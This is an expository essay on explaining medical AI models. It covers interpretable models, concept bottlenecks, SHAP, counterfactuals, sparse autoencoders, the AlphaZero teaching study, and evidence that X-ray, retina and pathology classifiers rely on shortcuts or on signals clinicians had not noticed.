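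A readable graph still needs interpreting. The predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, for instance through changes in activity or insurance. They suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat people over 85 differently, though it could also be an accident of the data. A model can also have too many terms to read. Their second model, which used 3,956 pieces of information about each patient to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days, performed as well as the best opaque method but had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues therefore displayed only the few that contributed most to a given patient's risk.

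Using clinicians' own categories can reduce accuracy. Medical experts on the original project had divided age and other measurements into ranges, such as 40–54 and 55–63 for age. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on these ranges instead of the exact values, its score fell by about 0.01. In other cases, human terms improve a model. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) reports experiments on 73 datasets from drug design, in which researchers gave neural networks about 100 chemists' definitions of molecular groups and rings. One type of network improved on 71 of the 73 datasets and another on 63. With enough data, a network might have learned these definitions itself, but chemists could supply them directly.

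Clinicians can also write part of the system. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes PEIRS, a program from the early 1990s that added comments to laboratory reports. Pathologists wrote and maintained its rules, about 950 in total. The paper recommends combining rules like these with learned models. In one of its illustrations, a rule identifies probable Alzheimer's disease from two blood markers, a memory test and a brain scan, and a language model then drafts a plan of care. A neurologist could check the rule, but the plan would still come from an opaque model.

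### Named findings between the image and the diagnosis

Additive models need inputs that mean something to the reader. A graph of how the brightness of one pixel affects the risk of pneumothorax would be useless to a radiologist, because that pixel would show different tissue if the patient stood slightly to the left.

*Concept bottleneck models* deal with this by splitting the work into two stages:

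c = g(x), then p = f(c)

The first stage, g, is an ordinary opaque network. It takes the film x and produces a list c of scores for findings that radiologists have names for, such as a visible lung edge, an absence of blood vessels beyond the edge, and a windpipe pushed to one side. The second stage, f, receives only these scores and can be a short formula. To train the system, developers need films on which radiologists have marked each finding as well as the diagnosis, and this marking takes a great deal of expert time.

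In return, a radiologist can dispute the system's scores. Suppose it gives the lung edge a score of 0.9, but she sees that the line is only a fold of skin. She changes the score to zero, and f calculates a new diagnosis. Srinvasan and colleagues propose that an explanation a person can refute must be intelligible to her. The scores meet this standard, but it is hard to know what would refute a heat map.

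The scores may nevertheless carry more than their names suggest. Suppose that developers train both stages together, and that the printed mark in the corner of the film helps to predict the diagnosis. The mark is not on the list of findings, but g can smuggle it through. When the lung edge is visible, g might give it a score of 0.97 if the film has a mark and 0.93 if it doesn't. Suppose f is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−100(c − 0.95)))

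where c is the score for the lung edge. The film with the mark then gets a probability of 88 per cent and the one without it gets 12 per cent. Anyone checking the scores would find both correct, since both say that the edge is visible. Yet the mark has decided the diagnosis. Engineers call this *leakage*.

Developers can reduce leakage by rounding each score to yes or no before passing it on, though a long list of yes-or-no values can still leak information. They can instead train f separately on the radiologists' own yes-or-no labels, so that it never learns to use the difference between 0.93 and 0.97. Both remedies may make the system less accurate if the diagnosis depends on something missing from the list. Some of the leaked information may be a real sign of disease that radiologists have not named, and a strict bottleneck would discard it along with the mark.

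Even without leakage, the model and clinicians share terms only from the list of findings onward. The first stage, which produces that list, remains a black box and may detect the lung edge by some shortcut.

### Whether there is a simple model to find

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She does not think this usually means giving up accuracy. For many problems, a great many models predict about equally well, and a set that large probably includes some simple ones. She therefore argues that developers should look for a simple model before settling for a black box.

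The pneumonia results fit Rudin's argument, since everything from logistic regression to the opaque methods scored between 0.843 and 0.858. One likely reason is that whether a patient dies depends on many things missing from the records. No model can predict these, so simple and complicated models perform about equally well. But Rudin's argument does not guarantee that a simple model exists. An astronomical number of rules fit a set of records with 20 findings, but that alone does not mean any of the short ones will work on new patients.

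The argument is most doubtful for images. A chest film usually contains most of what a radiologist needs to recognise a pneumothorax, so high accuracy is possible, but simple formulas applied directly to pixels tend to fall well short of it. They can do better when given findings instead of pixels, but extracting those findings normally takes a neural network. Rudin and her collaborators have developed networks that match parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and base the output on the matches. A radiologist can then see which patches the network matched, but not which similarities produced the match. Rudin told the magazine Nautilus, in about 2016, that in areas like vision "interpretations are completely within the eye of the beholder". She was criticising explanations produced after the fact, but people could equally disagree about why two patches match.

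### Dividing a prediction among the findings

If a hospital already has an opaque model, or cannot find a readable one that works, it may use post hoc explanation. The simplest methods score each input by its influence on the output. A common type of heat map colours each pixel by how much a small change in it would change the output, calculated with the same mathematics used in training. Another method, LIME, makes many altered copies of one patient's data, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model for similar cases.

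SHAP, also widely used, relies on a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Suppose a model predicts the risk that a patient with a severe infection will die. The baseline risk is 10 per cent. Raised lactate, a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen, brings it to 20 per cent on its own, and old age alone brings it to 15 per cent. A patient with both has a predicted risk of 40 per cent, and her doctor wants to know how much of the extra 30 points is due to each factor.

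The answer depends on which finding comes first, so the method tries both orders and takes the average:

| Order | Points for lactate | Points for age |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Age, then lactate | 40 − 15 = 25 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The credits add up to 30 points, which is one reason people like the method, but they hide how the model works. Lactate adds ten points by itself and age adds five. The other 15 come from an interaction that arises only when the patient has both, and the method gives 7.5 of them to each finding. If the doctor took the 17.5 literally, she would expect the model to predict a risk of 22.5 per cent for the same patient with normal lactate, but it would predict 15 per cent. The pair terms in Caruana and colleagues' model would have shown the interaction separately.

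The calculation has to cover every combination of findings, and the 46 findings in the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion combinations. Software therefore usually takes a sample or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model. When a combination leaves out a finding, the model must still be given a value in its place. Developers often use values from other patients, and choosing different patients can change the credits.

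### Changing the picture

A *counterfactual image* shows how a film would have to differ to change the classifier's conclusion. For the film with a score of 0.91, the program might search for the most similar film that scores below 0.5. The radiologist then compares the two. If the lung edge has disappeared, the edge probably mattered, and if only the mark in the corner has gone, the classifier was relying on the mark.

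Searching for the smallest change does not work well, because faint noise may be enough to lower the score, just as it led a network to label a panda a gibbon. Developers therefore add a second network that produces realistic X-rays and search only among the images it can make. An early experiment described in Nautilus shows how much such a restriction matters. Jason Yosinski and his colleagues adjusted an image pixel by pixel to get the strongest response from part of a network that recognised objects. They got ghostly but recognisable objects when a rule kept the image similar to natural pictures, but without it they got static that the network labelled with confidence.

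The restriction makes the images easier to understand but also affects what they show. Many patients with a pneumothorax have a chest drain, so a network that has learned to produce realistic films may remove the drain and the lung edge together. The radiologist would not know which removal changed the score. She could find out by asking for one film without the drain and another without the edge, if the software can make them.

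### Findings that are enough on their own

An *abductive explanation* is a smallest set of a patient's findings that guarantees the model's output, whatever the other findings are. In the lactate example, suppose the hospital raises an alarm at a predicted risk of 30 per cent. Neither finding alone brings the risk to that level, so the only abductive explanation for the alarm is raised lactate and old age together. This shows the interaction, which was not visible in the Shapley credits. If the alarm went off at 12 per cent, either finding would be enough, and the patient would have two explanations.

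A patient can have many more abductive explanations. Under the rule that flags anyone with at least ten of 20 findings, a patient with 12 has 66, because any ten of her findings guarantee the flag. Each explanation is correct, but a doctor who saw only one might wrongly conclude that the two findings it left out were irrelevant.

*Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) uses these explanations to compare a model's reasoning with a clinician's. It starts from *critical symptoms*, combinations of findings that clinicians regard as enough for a diagnosis. Under its strict definition, a model is aligned with clinicians on a case with these symptoms if it makes the diagnosis and every abductive explanation includes them. The relaxed definition requires only one such explanation. This seems more reasonable, because a model should not fail merely because other findings would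 also justify the diagnosis. However, the relaxed definition would also pass a model that could make the diagnosis from the patient's postcode alone, as long as another explanation included the critical symptoms.

Sonna and Grastien tried the method on three small datasets, using simple models with only yes-or-no inputs. They had no clinicians to supply the critical symptoms, so they searched the training data for combinations that always went with a positive label. Their experiments therefore demonstrate the comparison but don't measure how closely any model agrees with clinicians. The method would be much harder to apply to a large network that reads images. Thirteen yes-or-no findings give only 8,192 possible combinations, and even then a program may spend time checking some that no real patient could have. Sonna and Grastien mention earlier work that uses background knowledge to exclude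 these.

### Candidate concepts inside a network

The methods above describe a model in terms of its inputs. *Sparse autoencoders* are used to look for concepts in the model's activity between input and output. That activity is difficult to read directly because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things, and a single concept may be spread over many units.

Suppose one layer of the X-ray classifier has 512 units, so that each film produces a list a of 512 numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the list as a much longer one, s, with perhaps 8,192 entries, and then tries to reconstruct the original list from it. Call the reconstruction â. Training minimises

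(squared difference between a and â) + λ × (sum of the entries of s)

where the entries of s cannot be negative. The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many entries at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, most entries are zero for any given film, and perhaps 30 are not. Each entry is a candidate concept.

Researchers then have to work out what the candidates stand for. They might collect the films that activate entry 4,071 most strongly, find that nearly all of them show a chest drain, and label the entry "chest drain". To test whether the classifier uses the entry, they can set it to zero, put the reconstructed activity back into the network, and see whether the pneumothorax score falls. The reconstruction loses some of the original activity, so the method may miss part of what the classifier does.

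The name is a human guess, and Rudin's doubts apply to it. In a video that Nautilus describes, Yosinski picked out a single unit that seemed to respond to faces. Rudin told the magazine that such interpretations are inherently problematic. "You could have many explanations for what a complex model is doing," she said. To test the name "chest drain", a researcher could compare films showing a drain with films showing other tubes in the same place. If the entry responds to both, the name is wrong. Researchers may be unable to name some candidates at all, and those would be the place to look for alien concepts.

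### Whether an explanation can differ from the model and still be true

Rudin has a more general objection to post hoc explanation, which Babic and colleagues also raise against imitation models. She argues that if an explanation were completely faithful, "the explanation would equal the original model", and nobody would need the model. If the model is still needed, the explanation must therefore be wrong about it somewhere.

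This is a good argument against explaining a model with a second model that imitates it. If a network has learned only to count to ten, the hospital should replace it with the rule. But an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "Raised lactate and old age are enough to set off the alarm" is exactly true of the model in the example, yet it could not replace the model because it does not cover patients who lack one of the findings. The engineer's finding that covering the mark lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.12 is also true but leaves a lot out. Rudin's objection applies to such statements only if someone presents them as complete explanations.

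Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one that also matches the steps the model takes to reach them. To work out that a patient has ten of 20 possible findings, one program might count the findings present, while another counts those missing and subtracts from 20. Each would predict the other's outputs perfectly but misdescribe its steps. So an explanation that always matches a model's outputs may still be a poor account of how the model works.

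*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that post hoc explanations can be useful even though they are only approximations. Hatherley had previously worried, with Sparrow and Howard, that such explanations leave a doctor with two uncertain outputs to judge. Like Holm, Hatherley and colleagues compare the explanations with scientific models that are useful despite being partly false. They cite an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. They think a doctor who can do this partly understands what causes the output and can better decide how much weight to give it. They also cite a study in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate.

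Like London, they object to holding software to a higher standard than human experts, whose explanations can also be inaccurate or biased. But a junior doctor can question a consultant in ways she cannot question a heat map.

One of their own examples shows the limits of how useful an unfaithful explanation can be. A manager rejects a proposal to improve his organisation's computer systems, saying there is no money for it, when in fact he fears that the change would affect his own position. Lack of money may be a good justification, but he would still refuse if the money were found. Similarly, if an explanation wrongly named albumin as the reason for the recommendation against surgery, the teacher's surgeon could correct her albumin and find that the recommendation had not changed. An explanation can omit some steps, but a doctor who wants to act on it needs it to be right about what would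 change the output. The defence is therefore strongest for explanations that someone has tested by changing the stated reason and checking whether the output changes.

Hatherley and colleagues regard opacity as several problems that need different remedies, and they do not claim that post hoc explanations solve all of them. Some of their proposals concern the user. For example, software could require doctors to record their own judgement before they see the output, or show them several explanations instead of one.

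### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

All these methods could work as intended and still uncover something no clinician understands. Srinivasan and colleagues retell a story from 1977 in which there was nothing to recover. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had written a program for chess endings with a king and queen against a king and rook. It had worked out a move for every possible position in advance and stored the moves in a table. International masters took the side with the queen, which should win, but repeatedly failed to beat the program. They wanted an explanation of its bizarre defence, but the only one available was that the move was in the table.

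A neural network that does well on new cases cannot have only memorised old ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it must have found regularities in the data, although they allow that it may also have memorised some answers or learned faulty rules of thumb. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people can learn regularities that only a machine has found. They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

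AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations with the help of a neural network. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with others that it judged to be worse. They looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the activity after t moves of the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ is the activity after t moves of a worse one. In other words, the preferred plan always scores at least as high in this direction. Among the directions that qualified, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, to keep the concept free of irrelevant detail. They also looked for plans that worked by keeping a quantity low, in which case they reversed the inequality.

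To test each candidate concept, Schut and colleagues trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if this training helped the weaker version find the full program's moves in new positions, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because they could describe them just as well using positions from human games.

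Four grandmasters took part in the human experiment, three of them rated above 2700, which places them among the best players in the world. Each was tested on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table shows the share of puzzles in which they chose AlphaZero's move.

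| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 afterwards. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move and then retreated, because the pawn's new position would make a queen sacrifice work several moves later. One grandmaster had played the natural developing move, but saw the idea after studying the line. He found none of the four moves for this concept at first, and two of four in the new puzzles.

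The numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster's improvement amounts to a single puzzle. One player solved a puzzle for a concept before the lesson and missed another for the same concept afterwards. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. All four players studied AlphaZero's lines, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have gained from practice alone. Agreement with AlphaZero was also the only measure of success. It may understate what the players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

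The selection of concepts matters even more. The experiment covered only concepts that had already proved teachable to another network, so it gives no estimate of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The concepts also often combined ideas that chess players already have, such as gaining space or restricting the opponent's pieces, though AlphaZero gave these ideas unusual priority. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position. Still, the grandmasters seem to have learned something from examples, without anyone putting the concepts into words. This is some evidence that not every unfamiliar concept is untranslatable.

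Researchers could try the same method with radiologists, using films that strongly activate an unnamed concept. The results would be harder to interpret than in chess, where AlphaZero's wins are good reason to think its ideas are worth learning. A radiologist could learn from well-chosen films to call a pneumothorax whenever she saw a mark in the corner. Her agreement with the classifier would rise, and the experiment would be counted as a success.

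## What medical models have been found to rely on

It matters which cues a model uses, as well as whether people can learn them. A radiologist who learned to diagnose pneumothorax from a mark in the corner of the image would have learned something false about lungs. A classifier that responds to the edge of the lung uses a concept that radiologists share. Radiologists would also understand a classifier that responds to the mark, but they would reject the inference from the mark to pneumothorax. The argument that models and clinicians have no common basis holds only if the output is decided by a cue that no clinician could come to understand, even with teaching.

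Comparing models with clinicians requires knowing what clinicians rely on. Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, recorded seven radiologists and six residents as they explained 12 chest X-rays to colleagues. They pointed to a region, named what they saw in radiological terms such as "opacity", inferred a possible disease, and often proposed a next step. They hedged throughout, mentioned alternatives, and used facts from outside the X-ray, such as the patient's history. Kaufman and Kirsh expect networks to rely partly on patterns that nobody could put into words, but they studied only people, so others have had to test this.

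### Signals that clinicians had not seen

Ophthalmologists cannot normally tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could. They trained it on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested it on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 people. It scored 0.97 for sex, meaning that, given photographs from a random man and a random woman, it would tell which was which 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

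Poplin and colleagues also produced heat maps and asked ophthalmologists what the maps highlighted. For blood pressure, the maps mostly highlighted blood vessels, which made medical sense. For sex, they highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and the macula, the area of sharpest vision. These are most of the retina's landmarks, and the maps did not show how these features differed between men and women.

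Several groups then tried to find out what such networks rely on. In 2020 Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues measured visible features of the eyes of about a hundred healthy volunteers, including the course of the arteries and the colour of the retina. A simple formula combining these measurements scored 0.78 at predicting sex. In 2021 Edward Korot and colleagues trained another network to predict sex and tested it on patients at an eye hospital. It was right for 85.4 per cent of healthy eyes but only 69.4 per cent of eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula, which suggests that it relied partly on the fovea.

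The most thorough attempt came from Parsa Delavari and colleagues in 2023. They studied visualisations of what a network responded to and listed 14 ways men's and women's retinas might differ. Nine of the differences appeared in a new set of photographs, and five of those appeared again in a third set. For example, men's eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who went from doing no better than chance at telling the sexes apart to doing much better.

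At least some of the signal, then, seems to have been something nobody had looked for, since ophthalmologists already know a patient's sex and have no reason to study the retina to find out. Delavari and colleagues established that the differences exist and that people can learn them. However, the five signs have not been shown to account for the score of 0.97, and a network may use others as well.

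How models identify race has been harder to explain. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On chest X-rays from several American sources, the networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists know of no sign of race on such films. The researchers tested obvious explanations, but body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 and the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61. Removing the brightest pixels, which carry information about bone density, made little difference to the networks' performance.

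The X-rays were also filtered, either to remove fine detail and leave a blur or to remove broad shapes and leave only fine detail. The networks could still predict race from images so degraded that a radiologist could not have told they were X-rays.

Networks' ability to predict a patient's race from X-rays is probably the best evidence that they can use information in a medical image that people cannot see. People might still be able to understand that information, just as doctors understand blood sodium but need a machine to measure it. In 2024 William Lotter found that predictions of race changed with how hospitals had taken and processed the X-rays, including the field of view and the contrast. To the extent that the networks rely on such settings, a radiographer could understand the signal once someone had measured it. Nobody has yet fully explained the signal, so it is not known whether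 people could understand all of it.

Both teams had trained their networks to predict sex or race, so their results show that the images contain this information, but not that a network trained to find a pneumothorax uses it. To show that it does, a researcher would have to remove the information from such a network and see whether its scores changed.

Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a scale that dates from the 1950s, but Black patients in the United States tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade. In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from a study of 4,172 patients to predict the pain that patients reported instead of the radiologist's grade. The network's predictions accounted for 43 per cent of the racial gap in pain, compared with 9 per cent for the standard grade.

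The X-rays must therefore contain signs related to pain that the scale leaves out. The most likely reason is that the scale describes the damage radiologists thought important, in a population with few Black patients. Finding the missing signs would not have helped a network trained to copy the radiologists' grades. Pierson and colleagues did not identify the signs, so nobody knows whether a radiologist could learn to see them. The study does show that when a model departs from clinicians' categories, the categories may be flawed.

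### Shortcuts

A network can also outperform the clinicians' categories by using information unrelated to the body. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of the Mount Sinai films, 34.2 per cent were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of the NIH films.

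Knowing which hospital a film came from was very useful for predicting pneumonia, because about nine in ten films with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with one in five of the others. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film would score 0.861, while the trained network scored 0.931. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 8,386 of 8,388 films from Mount Sinai and 22,050 of 22,062 from the NIH.

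The heat maps highlighted the small metal letters that radiographers place at the edge of a film to show which side is left. These letters differ between hospitals, as does the mark in the corner. But the network could also use evidence about the hospital from other parts of the film. It may have used differences in how the machines process images, which are harder to point to than a metal letter.

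The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme example. In 2020, many developers had few X-rays of patients with the disease, so they took these from one collection and X-rays of other patients from a different one. Any difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee trained networks on such data. The networks performed almost perfectly on new X-rays from the same collections but much worse on X-rays from elsewhere. Heat maps and artificially altered X-rays showed that the networks relied on printed letters, the edges of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders. Editing these regions by hand changed the networks' scores.

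A patient's shoulders may look different on an X-ray because he was too ill to stand and had it taken lying down. In that case, the position of his shoulders reflects how sick he is and might help predict who dies, just as asthma helped predict who would survive pneumonia. But it is no reason to think he has COVID-19 rather than another serious illness.

These results weaken the case for trusting tests on films from the same source as the training films. They give little support to the claim that machines use concepts beyond human reach, since anyone can understand a metal letter or a raised shoulder. It was difficult only to discover that the networks used these cues. Differences in image processing may be invisible, but engineers can describe and measure them.

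It may be possible to remove a shortcut from a model once it has been identified. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, a preprint from June 2026, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut by training a tumour classifier on microscope images in which tissue folds, an accident of slide preparation, appeared with normal tissue. When they tested it on images in which the folds appeared with tumours, the share of tumours it detected fell from 99 per cent to 61 per cent. They had already used a sparse autoencoder to find five features that responded to folds, and setting these to zero raised the share to 95 per cent without retraining. The researchers knew which shortcut to look for, whereas a hospital would first have to suspect that one existed.

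### Where models and clinicians overlap

If removing information from an image changes a reader's judgement, the reader was probably using that information. Taro Makino and colleagues applied this test to radiologists and neural networks in 2022. Ten radiologists read 720 mammogram examinations, some of them blurred to remove fine detail, and the networks scored the same examinations with the same blurring.

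The result depended on the type of abnormality. For microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer, blurring the images made both the radiologists and the networks perform worse. Both may have needed to see the specks, or they may have used different fine details, and Makino and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. For soft-tissue lesions, such as lumps, the radiologists did about as well with blurred images, while the networks did worse. The networks were therefore using fine detail that the radiologists ignored, much of it outside the areas the radiologists had marked as most suspicious. When the researchers analysed both types of abnormality together, the difference disappeared.

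This is good evidence that radiologists and networks can reach the same diagnosis in different ways. The networks could have been using a texture in the surrounding breast that reflects a real risk of cancer, or a trace left by the equipment. Blurring shows the scale and rough location of a cue but not its meaning. Nobody in the study tried to describe the fine detail or teach it to radiologists, so it may be another feature that nobody had looked for.

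In a study published at the end of 2023, DeGrave, Lee and others used a more informative test on five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless spots. They trained a program to alter a photograph of the skin until a classifier changed its answer, while keeping the picture realistic. Dermatologists then described how the two versions differed. The program had altered some features that dermatologists look for themselves, such as the pattern of pigment within the spot, and some that they do not, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

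The same classifier can rely on one cue that clinicians also use and on another that is a shortcut, sometimes for the same patient. However, the study's design makes overlap with clinicians easier to find, because dermatologists can only report differences that they notice and can describe. The study would have missed any change the program made that was too subtle for them to see.

The most detailed study of intermediate steps is from 2025, when Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller language models, answered a question about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain below the ribs on the right, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The question was which one further symptom the doctor should ask about, and the model answered "visual disturbances".

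An obstetrician would give the same answer, because the findings suggest pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect vision. The question did not mention pre-eclampsia, but researchers using a method related to sparse autoencoders found that features for the pregnancy, the pain and the test results activated features for it, which made the answer about vision more likely. Features for diseases of the gallbladder and bile ducts were also active, but more weakly, like a second diagnosis a doctor keeps in mind. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's answer changed to loss of appetite, which would fit gallbladder disease.

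In this example the model and the clinician shared the concepts and at least one step of inference, and the researchers confirmed that step by interfering with it. But this is a single textbook case. Lindsey and colleagues named the features themselves, and they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A language model has also learned from what doctors write, so we would expect it to have some of their concepts. There is less reason to expect this of a network trained on images.

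### How many features clinicians can name

Sparse autoencoders split a network's activity into thousands of features. Researchers could show all of them to clinicians and count how many they recognise, which would be the most direct measure of how well the model's features match clinicians' own concepts. Nobody seems to have done this for a whole model, partly because it would take experts a very long time. Several groups have used language models as judges instead.

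The most complete count of this type is for MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of chest X-ray reports. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, extracted 16,384 features. For nearly every feature, they had the language model GPT-4o write a description based on examples that did and did not activate the feature, then tested how well GPT-4o could use the description to predict which new examples would activate it. On a scale where guessing scores about 0.5, only 288 features (1.8 per cent) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46 per cent) scored below 0.5.

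The test was too limited to show that 98 per cent of the model's concepts are alien. GPT-4o was given only the text that went with each film, because the researchers did not trust it to read X-rays. It could hardly have described a feature that responded to something visible that no report mentioned. A radiologist looking at the films might have done better. The autoencoder may also have split or mixed the model's concepts badly. The features that scored well include ones for chest tubes, twisted or calcified aortas, and the word "however", which hints at a problem in need of follow-up.

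A feature's label can be a good description and still be incomplete. Bouzid and colleagues strengthened individual features while the model was writing and observed how its reports changed. If a label is right, strengthening the feature should change only what the label describes. Even for the best feature, this happened in only 11.3 per cent of reports. In about 35 per cent of cases nothing changed, and often something unrelated did. When the researchers strengthened a feature labelled "immediate notification of findings by telephone", a report that had ruled out a pneumothorax now described a small one. Radiologists do telephone the ward about a new pneumothorax, so the feature may have more to do with urgent findings than with telephones, but this is a guess.

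Other studies with automated judges have similar limits. *MedSAE* (2025) used MedGemma, a medical language model, to name features of a network that links chest X-rays with text. The best name matched new examples with an accuracy of 0.82, but it combined fluid in the lungs, trapped air and air under the skin, which a radiologist would regard as separate findings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) studied networks trained on CT and MRI scans and found that ten features could preserve up to 87.8 per cent of the performance on later tasks. It also used a language model to confirm that features corresponded to single concepts. A doctor could read a short list of features more easily than a long one, but might not recognise the items on it.

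Pathologists have been more involved in studies of tissue. *Histoscope* describes a test in which two pathologists looked at groups of images that activated the same feature in a network for bowel tissue, without knowing how the software had classified the feature. They judged that 82 per cent of the groups showed a single pattern. They thought this was true of 32 of the 38 features that the software had labelled as mixtures, usually because the pattern occurred in several diagnoses. Software designed on the assumption that each concept belongs to one diagnosis can therefore underestimate how much people will recognise. The share of features with a medical name may be lower than 82 per cent, because it is easier to see that images have something in common than to name it.

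Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues, in *CytoSAE*, come closest to a count by clinicians of recognisable features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity of a network for images of blood cells and applied it to 189 people, some healthy and some with one of four genetic types of acute myeloid leukaemia. For two of these types, they picked out the 50 features that most favoured each over the other. Experts judged that 32 of the 50 features for one type showed something recognisable and specific to it, mostly large immature cells with segmented nuclei, but accepted only 10 of the 50 for the other.

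The experts may be able to recognise some of the remaining 58 features, because a feature also had to be specific to the disease. One that responded to a familiar type of cell found in many diseases would have failed. Some of the 58 may also be accidents of a small set of patients. Dasdelen and colleagues also asked a specialist with about 15 years of experience to review 50 features chosen without regard to disease. They report that these captured various meaningful features, but do not say how many.

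In a much larger study, Kim and colleagues used an autoencoder to find about 10,000 features in images from 32 kinds of cancer. Pathologists confirmed that features they examined were recognisable, but this study also doesn't report how many. It is more informative about what one classifier used. For images that the classifier had called breast cancer in a lymph node, switching off the five most influential features changed the answer to "normal" more than 80 per cent of the time. The top feature responded to sheets and cords of large cancer cells, which a pathologist would also look for. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) also recovered signs that pathologists already knew, in seven tasks that pathologists had put together. An older type of attribution, not restricted to a few concepts,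 did no better than random.

Kim and colleagues then turned to predicting from an ordinary slide whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the gene EGFR. Pathologists do not usually attempt this by eye, so it is a natural place to look for alien concepts. But the two most influential features showed "hobnailing", a long-established pathology term for cells that bulge into the space inside a gland like the heads of nails. Kim and colleagues present its link with EGFR as a new discovery, but it appears not to be, since Hironori Ninomiya and colleagues had reported a connection between hobnail cells and EGFR mutations in 2009. The association is also modest, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.33 across 530 patients, so much about the mutation cannot be predicted from hobnailing.

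Another study measured how much a model depends on features with medical names. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the arrangement of its glands. In pattern 3 the glands are separate and well formed, in pattern 4 they are fused, poorly formed or full of holes like a sieve, and in pattern 5 they have largely disappeared. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on biopsies. They then continued its training on 812 tissue samples in which panels of three pathologists had outlined these structures, so that some features would match the outlines, and this gave names to 69 features. A second network used all 2,048 features to grade the cancer.

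The table compares the effect of switching off the named features for each pattern on 100 slides with the effect of switching off 20 random sets of unnamed features, each matched to the named features in number and activity.

| Pattern | Named features switched off | Change in areas given that pattern | Change with random unnamed sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
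| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The network relies on the named features. Across all 506 test slides, removing the features for well-formed glands also increased the area graded as pattern 4 by 52 per cent. This resembles the reasoning of pathologists, who give a higher grade as the glands lose their form.

The overlap arises partly because Zafeiriou and colleagues trained the features to match the pathologists' outlines, so the experiment cannot show that the original network had those concepts by itself. Some features also fit their names badly. On samples held back from training, all 16 features for well-formed glands responded most strongly to those glands, but only one of the five features for comedonecrosis, dead tissue in the middle of a tumour, responded most strongly to it.

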